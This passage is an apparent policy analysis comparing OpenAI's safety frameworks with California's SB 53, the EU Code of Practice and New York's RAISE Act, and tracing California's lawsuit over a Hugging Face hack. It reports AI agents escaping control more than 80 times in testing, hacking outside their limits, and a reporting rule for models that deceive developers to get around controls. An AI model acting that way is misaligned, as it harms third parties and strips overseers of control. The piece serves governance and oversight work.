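The new document is broader in some ways. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks OpenAI assesses. But it contains fewer firm instructions. Its highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that Astra later met, but it has no equivalent of the halt rule. Instead, it provides that OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce that risk. It also omits the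 specific requirement for misalignment safeguards that caused the February dispute.

OpenAI may therefore have broken the halt rule in August 2026 without breaking the framework that California enforces. The Attorney General could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, and that the legal document refers readers to the older one for details of governance. The ban on misleading statements also covers what OpenAI writes about catastrophic risk in any document. Still, proving that a company broke a rule in its designated framework is easier than proving that a promise elsewhere was misleading.

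OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. It wants the Preparedness Framework to go beyond the law and to develop as the science improves, and a company may promise more if each experiment does not create a new liability. But readers then have to work out which promises are legally binding.

The legal document requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. Any exception process could use such conditions as triggers for ending an approval early. The framework does not require OpenAI to suspend a model when one of them occurs, but for models covered by EU law, it provides for a new risk assessment and an updated report.

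### Acceptable risk under the EU Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are compulsory, and following the Code is a recognised way to show compliance with them. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which may pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

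Under this chapter, a company must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and explain how it will use them. SB 53 also requires a company to describe thresholds, but not to set a standard for accepting risk.

The company must also leave a safety margin large enough to allow for weaknesses in the tests, improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose a company accepts models that score below 70 on a hacking test, and a new model scores 62. If better tools usually add 10 points within a few months of release, the 8-point margin is too small, and the company should add safeguards now instead of waiting for the model to reach 70.

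OpenAI sensibly gives its precautionary classifications as an example of a safety margin. For GPT-5.3-Codex, however, it applied this margin to the model's hacking ability but not to its autonomy.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not develop, release or use the model until the risk is acceptable. It may add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model, and must then reassess the risk. Under this rule, a company can replace a missing safeguard but cannot grant itself an exception for unacceptable risk. The weakness is that the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could make them too generous.

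OpenAI's legal framework is clearest about deployment. It allows development and internal use to continue when the residual risk is acceptable, which implies that both should stop when the risk is not acceptable. OpenAI should state this directly, because its worst known incident happened during internal testing.

### Responsibility inside the company and enforcement

The Code also requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk. Different people or bodies should oversee the risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance that the process works. This would help at a company like Meta, where the same two officers do several of these jobs.

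OpenAI assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The public summary of the framework does not identify the person who owns the risk of a particular model, but the full EU framework may contain more detail. Companies that sign the Code must give the European Commission's AI Office access to the unredacted version.

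The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, which gave the Code formal enforcement backing. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

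Any fine would be for breaching the AI Act, since the Code of Practice is voluntary. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act, so it has to show by other means that it manages the risks properly.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law close to SB 53, so New York also relies mainly on companies following their own published frameworks.

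New York's rules differ from California's mainly in reporting and supervision. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and it sets a higher maximum penalty for repeated violations.

| Question | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code and AI Act |
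|---|---|---|---|
| When do the rules apply? | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| Is there a minimum standard for accepting risk? | No | No | The company sets measurable criteria with a safety margin |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
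| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's original prohibition would have applied regardless of how a company worded its framework. Without it, New York shares California's problem that a company with a vague framework has less to comply with.

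### How California could check compliance

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a report led by Scott Singer on how to put SB 53 into practice. Under the approach in its title, companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check their claims. The report identifies the level of detail in frameworks as an important choice for California, and recommends stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but readers should be aware of these connections.

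The concern about incidents is justified, because SB 53 requires a company to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

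SB 53 gives California some means of checking whether large developers follow their published frameworks. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If they redact a published document, they must keep the redacted information for five years. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents can report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. But the law does not require an independent audit, and a company only has to describe how it uses outside assessors.

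To assess the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, investigators would need dated copies of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the first document in which OpenAI applied the autonomy condition. OpenAI's claim that the text was just badly worded would be more convincing if it had read the rule this way since 2025, whereas a condition that first appeared shortly before the launch would look more like an unrecorded exception. California could make such cases easier to check by requiring companies to keep a dated log of exceptions and disputed interpretations and give it to the state on request.

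California has had difficulty obtaining records from OpenAI. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November and has accused OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

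The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and responded to subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

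The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. These older laws matter because the state is asking for an injunction, a court order that could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework. If the state wins, a court could require better safeguards before further testing, even where OpenAI's framework would have let the work continue.
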